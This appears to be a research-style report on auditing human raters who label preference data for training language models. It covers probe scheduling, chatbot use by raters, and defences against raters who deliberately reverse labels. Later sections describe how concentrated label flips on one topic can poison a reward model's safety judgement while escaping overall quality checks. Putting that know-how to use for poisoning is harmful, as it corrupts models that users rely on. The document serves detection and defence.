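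Scheduled inspections are best when the regulator mainly wants information and the firm needs little encouragement. An inspection the day after the last one would reveal almost nothing new, so the regulator should wait until quality has had time to change. When information and encouragement both matter, the best policy can be to wait for a period after each inspection and then inspect at random. Varas and colleagues find that costly effort and costly inspections favour random timing over a schedule. Random inspection at a constant rate is also best in the limiting case where quality changes extremely fast and inspections are correspondingly cheap.

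Gold questions, which are comparisons with known answers, cost little, but each measures attention on only one comparison. A rater can read that comparison carefully and guess on the next, so tests of diligence should come at random. Skill lasts much longer than attention, so an auditor can announce a Friday test on a new guideline, and a rater who studies for it will still know the rule on Monday. Expert re-labelling can also follow a fixed schedule if the expert picks comparisons at random from the past month, because the rater can no longer change those labels.

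In other models, the best way to monitor depends on the relationship between the two sides. In *Dynamic Monitoring Design* (Wong, 2022), an employer chooses what to monitor and when, and uses dismissal to motivate sustained effort. The best monitoring produces bad news at random times, and the employer dismisses the worker as soon as it arrives. The news becomes rarer and more precise the longer the worker stays. In *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021), the inspected party can choose to admit a problem. Scheduled inspections are then best, and the inspector suspends them while the admitted problem lasts. A developer could give raters a similar option by letting them stop early without a penalty when they are tired, though neither model was designed for labelling.

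### What a predictable adaptive schedule gives away

Adaptive testing uses fewer probes by temporarily not testing raters who appear reliable. If raters can predict those periods, the probe rate in the deterrence condition falls to zero and no penalty is large enough to deter them. In the earlier DE-CuSum example, a single correct answer can pause probing for the next 59 comparisons. A rater who knew this could save $11.80 worth of effort by guessing on all 59.

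The policies that POMDP programs compute have the same weakness. They normally assign one action to each belief, so the same record always leads to the same decision. This does no harm in Bragg and colleagues' simulations, where lapses happen by chance. A strategic rater, however, could learn that tests are frequent at the start and after a mistake, although hiding the tests makes this pattern harder to learn.

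The auditor can protect an adaptive policy with a minimum rate of random probes, which the deterrence condition provides. If a failure costs the rater $20, guessing adds 40 points to the chance of failing and saves $0.20, the minimum rate is

0.20 / (0.4 × 20) = 2.5%

Each comparison would then have at least a one-in-40 chance of being a probe, even after a long run of good work. The adaptive policy could add more probes when a rater looks suspicious. Unexpected tests can detect carelessness but can't deter it, so raters would also need to know that random tests exist.

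### Combining gold questions with peer comparison

Comparing raters with one another costs less than gold questions, but it fails when many of them are wrong together. Qiu, Squicciarini and colleagues (2018), in *CrowdEval*, propose using gold questions mainly when that danger is high. Their method works in rounds:

1. It scores each worker against the known answers to gold questions and the majority's answers to the rest.
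2. It uses these scores to estimate how many workers are reliable and how many are "malicious", a group that includes careless workers as well as people with an agenda.
3. It sets the share of gold questions for the next round, weighing their cost against the expected error in the scores.

Scoring workers against the majority answer can make a bad workforce look good. If four of ten workers give the right answer and six give the wrong one, the method marks the six as correct, and the group's average accuracy appears to be 60% when it is really 40%. Qiu and colleagues prove that this error is always an overestimate, so they add a correction that raises the share of gold questions.

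If r is the share of gold questions and P_e is the chance that the majority is wrong, the squared error in workers' scores is proportional to

(1 − r)² × P_e²

When most workers are reliable, P_e is close to zero and gold questions add little. When P_e is high, raising r from 30% to 70% cuts the squared error by 82%.

Qiu and colleagues first tested the method on 10,947 answers from 267 people on Mechanical Turk, who had judged whether web addresses belonged to reliable news sites. The share of workers following instructions to behave maliciously rose from about 20% in the first 12 rounds to about 50% in the last 13. The ideal share of gold questions rose from zero to about 70% as a result. The method followed this shift closely and reduced the error in workers' scores by 59.1% compared with a constant 30% of gold questions. It also did better than a version that set a separate share for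 each worker, which took six or seven rounds to respond to the change because many workers' latest records were out of date.

In a live test of 16 rounds, the share of malicious workers rose from 20% to 50% in the tenth. The method raised its share of gold questions from zero to about 70% almost at once. (The paper reports 32,000 answers, but 16 rounds of 20 questions with ten workers each make 3,200.)

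These experiments show that the method can track a sudden change across a workforce, but they don't test strategic behaviour. The bad workers were following instructions instead of weighing pay against effort, and no worker could tell which questions were gold. The method also asks no gold questions while everyone appears reliable, which strategic workers might exploit, because only comparison with colleagues would then deter guessing.

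That deterrent can be strong on clear preferences and weak on close ones. If nine careful colleagues judge a comparison on which opinion splits 90 to 10, a careful rater matches their majority 90% of the time and a guesser 50%. On a 60–40 comparison, the careful rater matches it only 55% of the time. If all nine colleagues guess, a careful rater matches their majority 50% of the time on any comparison, the same as a guesser, so once carelessness has spread, peer comparison gives no rater a reason to be the first to read carefully again.

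### How many raters use a chatbot?

A rater can also save effort by asking a language model to choose. The contractors who spoke to Cox said this happened on OpenAI projects, but most published measurements of the practice cover people writing free text for surveys and research.

Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free text from crowd workers, 44 had noticed language-model use, and the share rose to 60% among those with more than five years' experience. These figures count researchers who saw at least one case, so they don't measure the share of workers who use language models. Nine respondents admitted using generative AI to complete parts of the survey itself.

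Velutharambath and colleagues cite two estimates of how many workers use language models. Veselovsky and colleagues (2023) estimated that 30% to 40% relied on them to produce text, and Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that 34% of Prolific participants said they had used one for open-ended questions. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), only 8% of participants in a five-minute Prolific survey copied and pasted in ways that suggested a language model. The three Prolific versions had 150 participants in total, so 8% of one version may be only about four people. The method can also mistake people for chatbots and miss chatbot users who don't paste.

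The figures measure different things: an estimate for text production, self-reported chatbot use, and suspicious behaviour in one short survey. None covers preference raters. Clicking on an answer takes less effort than writing a paragraph, so raters are less tempted to use a chatbot, but they could easily be more tempted when they have to read two long medical answers and justify a choice.

### Why gold questions may miss it

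The deterrence condition does not hold for these raters because using a chatbot saves effort without making them much more likely to fail a test. *Are Large Language Models the future crowd workers of Linguistics?* (2025) cites several studies in which language models matched or surpassed crowd workers on labelling tasks. Gold questions with almost certain answers are probably among the easiest comparisons for a chatbot.

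Suppose careful people pass 99% of gold questions and a chatbot passes 98%. If 10% of items are gold questions and using the chatbot saves a rater $0.20 of effort per item, the penalty for failing a gold question would have to be $200 to deter its use. A CUSUM with a threshold of ln 1000 would need about 1,800 gold questions to detect that a rater had switched to the chatbot. If the chatbot passes 99.5%, it fails less often than careful people do, so no penalty for failure can deter its use, and linear pay will reward it.

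Checks on less certain comparisons can even score raters who copy a chatbot above careful raters. Suppose the chatbot always picks the response that most people prefer. On a question where people split 60–40, a rater who copies it will agree with an expert 60% of the time, while a careful rater will agree only 52% of the time. The rater who copies will also repeat earlier choices perfectly if the chatbot does.

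The labels still lose information the developer wanted. If 30 of 100 raters copy this chatbot on a 60–40 question, the share choosing the favourite rises from 60% to 72%. A reward model that fits these labels will learn a reward gap of 0.94 between the two responses instead of 0.41. The developer will conclude that people largely agree on a question that divides them.

### Other signs of chatbot use

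Unusually close agreement on questions that divide raters could be a useful sign that some aren't choosing independently. Two careful raters who do choose independently agree 52% of the time on comparisons that split raters 60–40, so they have about a 0.1% chance of agreeing on ten in a row. But a thousand raters form almost 500,000 pairs, and roughly 700 of them would agree on all ten by chance. With 30 shared comparisons, a chance match anywhere in the workforce becomes very unlikely.

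Real people don't choose independently, however. Two raters who both like short answers may agree on all 30 comparisons, so the comparisons should differ in many ways, and close agreement is only a reason to look further. Low agreement doesn't clear anyone, because raters may use different chatbots or get different answers from the same one. No published experiment appears to have tested this check on preference raters.

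Researchers who collect text rely mostly on style and speed to detect language-model use. Of the 44 who told Velutharambath and colleagues that they had seen it, 28 mentioned an AI-like writing style and 28 mentioned unusually fast work. Fourteen noticed close similarity between workers' answers, and nine had workers who volunteered that they had used a tool. Only five used automated detectors, which Velutharambath and colleagues consider unreliable, especially on paraphrased text or unfamiliar subjects. Checking style can help when raters write justifications, but not when they supply only preference labels.

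Completion time is useful for checking both kinds of task. A rater who chooses between two 800-word answers in ten seconds hasn't read them, whether or not a chatbot was involved. For this reason, Velutharambath and colleagues regard very fast completion as a robust sign of low effort. Completion time is less informative about a rater who works at a normal speed.

*Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) recommends recording typing rhythm, mouse movements, window changes and attempts to copy or paste, which it argues are harder for software to imitate than human writing. Preference tasks involve little typing, so the auditor would rely mainly on mouse movements, window changes and copying. These can also have innocent explanations. For example, a careful rater judging the ibuprofen answers should probably leave the page to look up the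 interaction.

An auditor who relies on copying data could easily accuse honest people. *A Penny for Your Prompts* found at least one copy or paste in 30.7% of responses and did not treat a single event as evidence of language model use. Suppose 100 of 1,000 raters use a chatbot, and an auditor flags anyone who copies or pastes once. If the rule flags 80 of those 100 and 30% of the other raters, 270 of the 350 flagged raters will not have used a chatbot.

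In the survey, 31 researchers found workers using language models despite taking precautions beforehand. Of these, 21 had warned workers against it, 19 had used attention checks and ten had disabled copying and pasting. Velutharambath and colleagues add that a warning may give some workers the idea. The survey can't show how much use the precautions prevented, because it didn't compare these studies with similar ones that took none.

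## How do audits fare against raters who want to corrupt the labels?

Penalties can influence a rater who wants to save effort, but one who wants the labels to be wrong may accept losing a bonus. An adversarial rater also has a reason to do most of the work well, because good work keeps them on the project. *Coping with Unreliable Workers in Internet-based Computing* (2013), which concerns computing jobs handed out over the internet, uses rewards and punishments to keep self-interested workers honest and reputation scores to cope with malicious ones.

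### Why intent is harder to observe than skill

A rater who knows nothing about drug interactions makes mistakes whenever the subject comes up, in both probes and ordinary comparisons. An adversarial rater can choose which answers to get wrong. They could judge recipes, travel plans and computer code honestly and reverse their answers only on drug interactions, so most of their labels would be as good as anyone's.

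A decision model that allows only for diligent or guessing raters would classify a malicious rater who gives many correct answers as skilled and diligent, and so would send that rater fewer probes.

An auditor can't tell a rater's motive from a pattern of wrong answers alone, even a consistent one. A rater who always prefers the response that leaves out a warning may want to cause harm, or may have read a guideline about brevity too literally. The auditor has to infer the intent from the rater's later answers, for example by explaining the guideline and testing the rater again.

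### One topic in a hundred

Suppose an honest rater is right on 90% of probes. A second rater is equally skilled but reverses every answer on one topic, which makes up 1% of the items. On that topic, the second rater is right only 10% of the time. Their overall accuracy is

0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.892

or 89.2%. To distinguish 89.2% from 90% with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 90% chance of detection, the auditor needs about 12,000 probes. If one comparison in ten is a probe, the rater would have to do 120,000 comparisons. At ten minutes each, that is about ten years of full-time work.

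Probes on the topic itself separate the two raters quickly, because one passes 90% of them and the other passes 10%. Using Wald's test with the same 5% limits as before, the auditor can stop once the counts of right and wrong answers differ by two in either direction. This takes 2.4 probes on average and gives the wrong verdict about 1% of the time.

Auditors can get much of this saving without writing any new probes. In a random set of probes, 1% will fall on the topic, so about 240 general probes would supply the 2.4 on-topic probes needed.

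| What the auditor looks at | Approximate number of probes needed |
|---|---|
| Overall pass rate | 12,000 |
| Pass rate by topic, with probes spread at random | 240 |
| Pass rate on the corrupted topic, with probes aimed at it | 2–3 |

An auditor who already sends general probes should therefore record each probe's topic, because this kind of corruption does not show up in the overall pass rate, even when the auditor's records contain evidence of it.

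### Which topics to probe

The last two rows of the table assume that the auditor knows which topic to examine. If the auditor applies the same test to each of 100 topics, an honest rater has a 71% chance of failing at least one by bad luck. Requiring a lead of four wrong answers instead of two cuts this risk to 1.5%, but takes about five probes per topic, or 500 per rater. Few raters stay long enough to make that worthwhile.

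The auditor could instead choose ten topics and require a lead of three. The chance of a false alarm would be about 1.4% per honest rater, and the audit would take 37 probes. But it would miss a rater who corrupted labels only on a topic outside those ten. The auditor therefore has to guess where corrupted labels would do the most harm, or where someone would have a reason to corrupt them. Drug interactions, self-harm, election procedures and computer security are plausible candidates.

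Pooling results from many raters helps with this choice. Suppose 500 raters each answer one gold question about drug interactions. If they are all honest, about 90% will pass, with a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. If one in ten reverses their answer, only about 82% will pass. The auditor can't yet tell who is responsible, but a drop that large would justify more probes on the topic. A single adversarial rater among the 500 would lower the pass rate by less than 0.2 points, so this check works only against a group.

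A rater who doesn't know a topic should be right about 50% of the time when choosing between two responses. A rater who is right only 10% of the time must usually know, or think they know, which response the auditor expects. By Wald's approximation, it takes about seven probes to distinguish that rater from someone who guesses. However, an honest rater who misunderstands a guideline can also have a pass rate that low, and a rate near 50% could mean ignorance, carelessness or partial sabotage.

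Matters of taste are much harder to protect. Suppose careful people split 60–40 on a political question, and an adversarial rater always chooses the less popular side. An honest rater then agrees with an expert 52% of the time, and the adversarial one 40%. Telling the two apart takes nearly 150 expert checks. Even then, the auditor can't distinguish the adversarial rater from someone who sincerely holds the minority view, and repeated comparisons don't help.

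### How much damage can a few labels do?

The harm depends heavily on where the wrong labels fall. Suppose a developer collects one million labels, of which 10,000 concern drug interactions, and raters choose the better response 90% of the time. A reward model that fits these labels learns a reward gap of 2.20 between the better and worse responses. If 10,000 reversed labels are scattered evenly over the dataset, the gap falls only to 2.11. But if 5,000 reversed labels, 0.5% of the dataset, all concern drug interactions, they cancel the preference on that topic completely.

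Experiments on preference data also find that a small share of wrong labels can do serious damage in one area. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on about 102,000 safety-related preference pairs. With the original labels, the larger of their two models scored 94.9 on a standard safety test and 89.1 on a test of ordinary chat. When they reversed a small, deliberately chosen set of labels and trained new models, the safety score fell substantially while the chat score barely changed. A developer who monitored only general quality could have missed the damage.

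Shi and colleagues could examine the whole dataset before choosing which labels to change, whereas a rater sees only their own assignments, so their result is closer to a worst case than to what one hostile rater would achieve. They also used their method for defence, improving the reward models' safety scores by removing a small number of pairs it identified as suspect. An auditor could have experts recheck such pairs instead of deleting them.

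Some experiments report effects from corrupting under 1% of labels, while theoretical work suggests that certain attacks need many more. According to *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), Nika and colleagues showed in 2025 that the number of new pairs an attacker must add to mislead training grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset.

The two findings may be compatible. The number of corrupted labels an attack needs could grow in proportion to the dataset and still be a small percentage of it, since 0.5% of one million labels is 5,000 and 0.5% of ten million is 50,000. The attacks also have different goals, and moving a model's overall behaviour towards a chosen target should take more labels than spoiling its judgement on one topic. Neither line of work measures how many labels real raters corrupt, so an auditor can't use either to estimate the likely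 damage on a given project.

### When raters work together

Collusion weakens both gold questions (hidden test items with known answers) and comparisons between raters. Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, found that colluding workers can identify which items are likely to be gold questions when the set of gold questions is limited. Colluding raters can also outvote honest ones in comparisons.

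A developer therefore needs protection that still works when the auditor fails to catch the people responsible. Researchers have proposed several methods, though most come from crowd labelling, and each relies on a different assumption about the raters or the data.

### Relying on a small set of trusted judgements

Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, consider a manager who wants to pick the best items from a large collection. The items might be responses written by some workers and rated by others. Only a fraction α of the raters needs to be reliable, and α can be less than half. The rest may lie, collude and know exactly how the reliable raters behave.

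The method depends on reliable raters roughly agreeing about which items are best:

1. The manager assigns items to raters at random, with a limit on how many each rater gets.
2. An algorithm uses the overall pattern of ratings to estimate which items each rater would put at the top, including items they never saw.
3. The manager personally judges a small random sample of items.
4. The algorithm keeps the estimates that best fit the manager's judgements and uses their average to choose the final set.

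If a quarter of the raters are reliable, the workforce can contain at most four separate groups of that size, so the manager needs only enough trusted judgements to tell which group is reliable. Without any trusted judgements, this can be impossible, because a dishonest group could behave exactly like the reliable one but favour different items, and the ratings would not show which group to believe.

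Steinhardt and colleagues prove that, with 99% probability, the chosen items will have an average quality at most ε below that of the true best set. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the necessary amounts of work are

- ratings per rater: 1 / (βα³ε⁴)
- judgements by the manager: 1 / (βε²)

where β is the fraction of items the manager wants to keep. Neither amount grows with the number of raters, provided the number of items grows no faster. This means that the manager doesn't have to check more items when the workforce doubles.

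However, the raters may have to do a great deal of work. If half of the raters are reliable, the manager wants to keep half of the items, and ε is 0.2 on a quality scale from 0 to 1, the formulas give 10,000 ratings per rater and 50 judgements by the manager. Reducing ε to 0.1 raises these to 160,000 ratings and 200 judgements. The formulas omit constants that could change these figures considerably, and Steinhardt and colleagues think that the number of ratings per rater can probably be reduced. The number of judgements by the manager is already close to the theoretical minimum.

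The guarantee also requires reliable raters to make independent errors and to agree broadly with the manager. They don't have to be very accurate. In an example from Steinhardt and colleagues, they match the manager's judgement only 60% of the time, although the possible loss of quality then rises to 6ε. The independence requirement is harder to meet with preference raters, who may share a workplace, a guideline or a chatbot. The paper's main results are proofs, with no experiments on people, so their practical value for preference labels is unknown.

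### Scoring raters by their disagreements

*Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman, 2017) presents a method for finding raters whose disagreements stand out. The method assumes that most raters are honest instead of requiring trusted judgements.

Their simpler method penalizes every rater on each item where raters disagree. If nine people choose A and one chooses B, each of the nine receives a penalty of 1/9 and the tenth receives a penalty of 1. A rater's score is their average penalty. This works against people who always give the same answer, but it fails if hostile raters outnumber honest ones on an item. With five honest raters and six hostile ones, each honest rater receives a penalty of 1/5 and each hostile rater only 1/6.

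The second method assigns one whole penalty to a single rater on each side of a disagreement. The algorithm distributes these penalties among raters as evenly as possible across all the items. Suppose nine raters choose A and a tenth chooses B on each of 40 comparisons. The nine split 40 penalties, so each takes four or five, while the tenth takes 40 alone. The method adds up penalties instead of averaging them, so a rater who causes many disagreements gets a poor score even if they also do a lot of good work.

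Jagabathula and colleagues prove that no method can identify every adversary from labels alone, because a hostile group can make itself indistinguishable from an equally large group of honest raters. They also show that if every item has labels from r honest raters, k hostile raters can make the right answer impossible to determine on at least about k/(2r) items, whichever method the developer uses to combine the labels. With five honest labels per item, 100 hostile raters can do this to at least about ten items. Doubling the honest labels to ten halves that minimum to about five.

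The actual damage is at least as large as these figures and may be greater. When honest raters never make mistakes, a version of the second method keeps the worst possible damage within a constant multiple of the unavoidable minimum, but this guarantee weakens if some of them do. Honest raters will often disagree on a preference that divides people 60–40, so the guarantee offers little protection in such cases.

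The researchers tested both methods on five sets of crowd labels, including judgements about the mood of tweets and the relevance of documents. They removed up to ten workers with the highest penalties, then combined the remaining labels using six different algorithms. The more robust method improved accuracy by an average of 9.8%, but about half of that came from one algorithm that had worked badly to begin with. For a simple majority vote, average accuracy rose from 78.8% to 81.7%.

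Even these improvements are probably somewhat optimistic, because each result uses whichever number of removals worked best. The tests also didn't include known saboteurs. Many of the removed workers gave nearly all items the same label or answered without regard to the truth. In separate simulations, 70% to 94% of the workers removed were adversarial or unreliable. The simulated adversaries answered at random or always gave the same label, so they were much easier to catch than someone who reverses answers on a single topic.

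For subjective items, Jagabathula and colleagues treat the majority opinion as the right answer, so their method penalises honest raters with unusual tastes. They found possible examples in their own data, where some workers judged one kind of tweet accurately and the other kind badly, and they suggest these workers may have had a different view of what counted as positive. Like other comparisons between raters, the method also needs several labels for each item.

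More advanced methods of combining labels aren't necessarily safer. *The Importance of Being Earnest in Crowdsourcing Systems* (2014) reports that even rough information about workers' reliability improved results, but that one advanced method could perform extremely poorly against adversaries.

### Giving accurate raters more weight

Instead of removing a rater, a developer can reduce their influence as evidence builds up. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, propose a method for raters who exaggerate their opinions to pull the result towards their own taste. Each rater reports a probability that response A is better, and the system takes a weighted average of the reports. Later, it learns from customers which response they actually preferred and updates each rater's weight:

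new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error)

Here α is a step size, unrelated to the fraction of reliable raters. The error is the difference between the reported probability and the customers' eventual choice, recorded as 1 or 0. Squaring the error removes the rater's reason to exaggerate. Suppose a rater believes A has a 70% chance of being preferred. Reporting 0.7 gives an expected squared error of 0.21, while reporting 1 raises it to 0.30.

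Raters who want as much weight as possible do best by reporting honestly. Hao and Duan also prove a limit on regret, which measures how much worse the system predicts customers' choices than the most accurate single rater. Total regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, so the average regret per round approaches zero. The average regret may not approach zero if the system uses a simple average or the median of all raters.

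An adversarial rater may not care how much weight its reports get, so the argument that raters will report honestly no longer applies. The system can still reduce that rater's influence. Suppose an honest rater reports 0.9 for responses that customers prefer 90% of the time, and a hostile one reports 0.1. Suppose also that the step size is 0.12, which is roughly what Hao and Duan's formula gives for five raters and 100 rounds. The hostile rater then has 45% of the honest rater's weight after ten rounds and almost none after 100.

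A rater who reverses labels only on one topic, which makes up 1% of items, would lose much less weight. After 100 rounds, they would still have about 93% of the honest rater's weight, because a single weight hides the bad topic just as an overall pass rate does. Separate weights for each topic would help, but they would take longer to learn.

The method depends on customers revealing reliable preferences soon after the raters report theirs. This may be possible for a writing tool whose users choose between two drafts. It seems less realistic for medical safety, where a customer may prefer a reassuring answer that turns out to be wrong. Hao and Duan's simulations used prompts from a dataset of Reddit posts but generated both the raters' opinions and the true preferences at random. The system gave more weight to the more accurate simulated raters, but it hasn't been tried on real raters who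 misreport.

### Training that tolerates flipped labels

The developer can also change how the model learns instead of auditing the raters. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) adapts direct preference optimisation to withstand up to K reversed labels, without anyone needing to know which labels are wrong or who supplied them.

In the type of model studied, the developer can calculate in advance how strongly reversing each pair's label would affect training. The first method removes the K pairs with the greatest potential effect, whether or not their labels are correct. A gentler version keeps these pairs but gives them less weight. Both versions can add a penalty that discourages the model from moving far from its starting point.

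Yang and colleagues prove a limit on the distance between a model trained this way on corrupted data and an ordinary model trained on clean data. The limit has two parts. One comes from losing or discounting correct labels, and the other from reversed labels that remain in the data. For the first method, the second part is at most

K × δ / (N − K)

where N is the number of pairs and δ is the greatest potential effect of any pair that remains. Removing influential pairs makes δ smaller, but it also discards information. If more than K labels are wrong, the guarantee no longer holds.

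In the experiments, researchers reversed labels in real preference datasets. In the main test, they reversed 30% of 160,000 training labels, which they describe as a severe stress test and not an estimate of real attacks. The table shows how much each model's choices differed from those of a model trained on clean labels. Lower is better, and zero means no difference.

| Reversed labels | Training method | Distance from clean model |
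|---|---|---|
| The most influential pairs | Ordinary | 0.155 |
| The most influential pairs | Less weight on influential pairs | 0.064 |
| The most influential pairs | Influential pairs removed | 0.018 |
| Chosen to move the model towards a target | Ordinary, with penalty | 0.130 |
| Chosen to move the model towards a target | Less weight on influential pairs, with penalty | 0.123 |
| Chosen to move the model towards a target | Influential pairs removed, with penalty | 0.118 |

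Removing influential pairs cut the distance by 88% when the reversed labels were exactly the ones the method looks for. It improved on the matching ordinary method by only 9% against the targeted attack. When fewer labels were reversed, losing correct data could do more harm than the attack. A developer who suspects 1% of labels are corrupt therefore can't assume this defence will help.

The main experiments trained simple models, far smaller than a modern chatbot, on fixed numerical descriptions of text. Yang and colleagues also ran preliminary tests on small models of a more flexible type, but their guarantees don't cover those models. The developer still has to choose K, and an audit can help estimate it. If each rater may supply at most 2,000 labels and the developer wants protection against five hostile raters, K should be 10,000.

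### Limiting one rater's share of the data

Steinhardt and colleagues cap how many labels any one person can supply. They assign items at random and remove any excess above twice the intended number per rater. They also limit how many items each rater can place in the top group, so that someone who gives high ratings freely doesn't gain extra influence.

For preference labels, the cap should apply to each topic as well as to the whole dataset. In the project with 10,000 labels on drug interactions, a rater who supplies 2,000 of the million labels could spend all 2,000 on that topic if allowed to choose their own tasks. The table shows what the reward model would learn if that rater reversed all their answers on the topic and everyone else was honest.

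| Rater's labels on the topic | Share of the topic's labels | Labels favouring the better response | Learned reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 90% | 2.20 |
| 20, from random assignment | 0.2% | 89.8% | 2.18 |
| 100, from a 1% cap | 1% | 89.2% | 2.11 |
| 2,000, with no limit | 20% | 74% | 1.05 |

The cap works even if the rater passes every probe, but it assumes that each account belongs to a different person and that the rater acts alone. Fifty colluding raters who each stayed within a 1% cap could supply half of the topic's labels and reduce the gap to zero. If the project had 500 raters and assigned tasks at random, the same 50 would supply about 10% of the topic's labels, and the gap would fall to 1.52. Jagabathula and colleagues note that payment details make it harder for one person to open many accounts, but some of the contractors Scale caught managed to return.

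None of these papers tests a cap on labels per rater separately, so the evidence for caps is mostly arithmetic. Caps also require more auditing. Collecting one million labels takes 500 raters at 2,000 labels each, or 5,000 raters at 200 each. If it takes 12 probes to clear a good rater, the smaller cap would raise the number of initial probes from about 6,000 to 60,000, and each rater would leave before the auditor could learn much about changes in their work.

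A cap on each rater's share of the labels is harder to apply to specialist topics. If the developer has only 20 doctors to judge drug interactions, each must supply an average of 5% of the labels. A 1% cap would require at least 100 doctors. A developer who can't find them could ask two or three doctors to judge each of the most important comparisons, which would limit each doctor's influence but take two or three times as much of their time.
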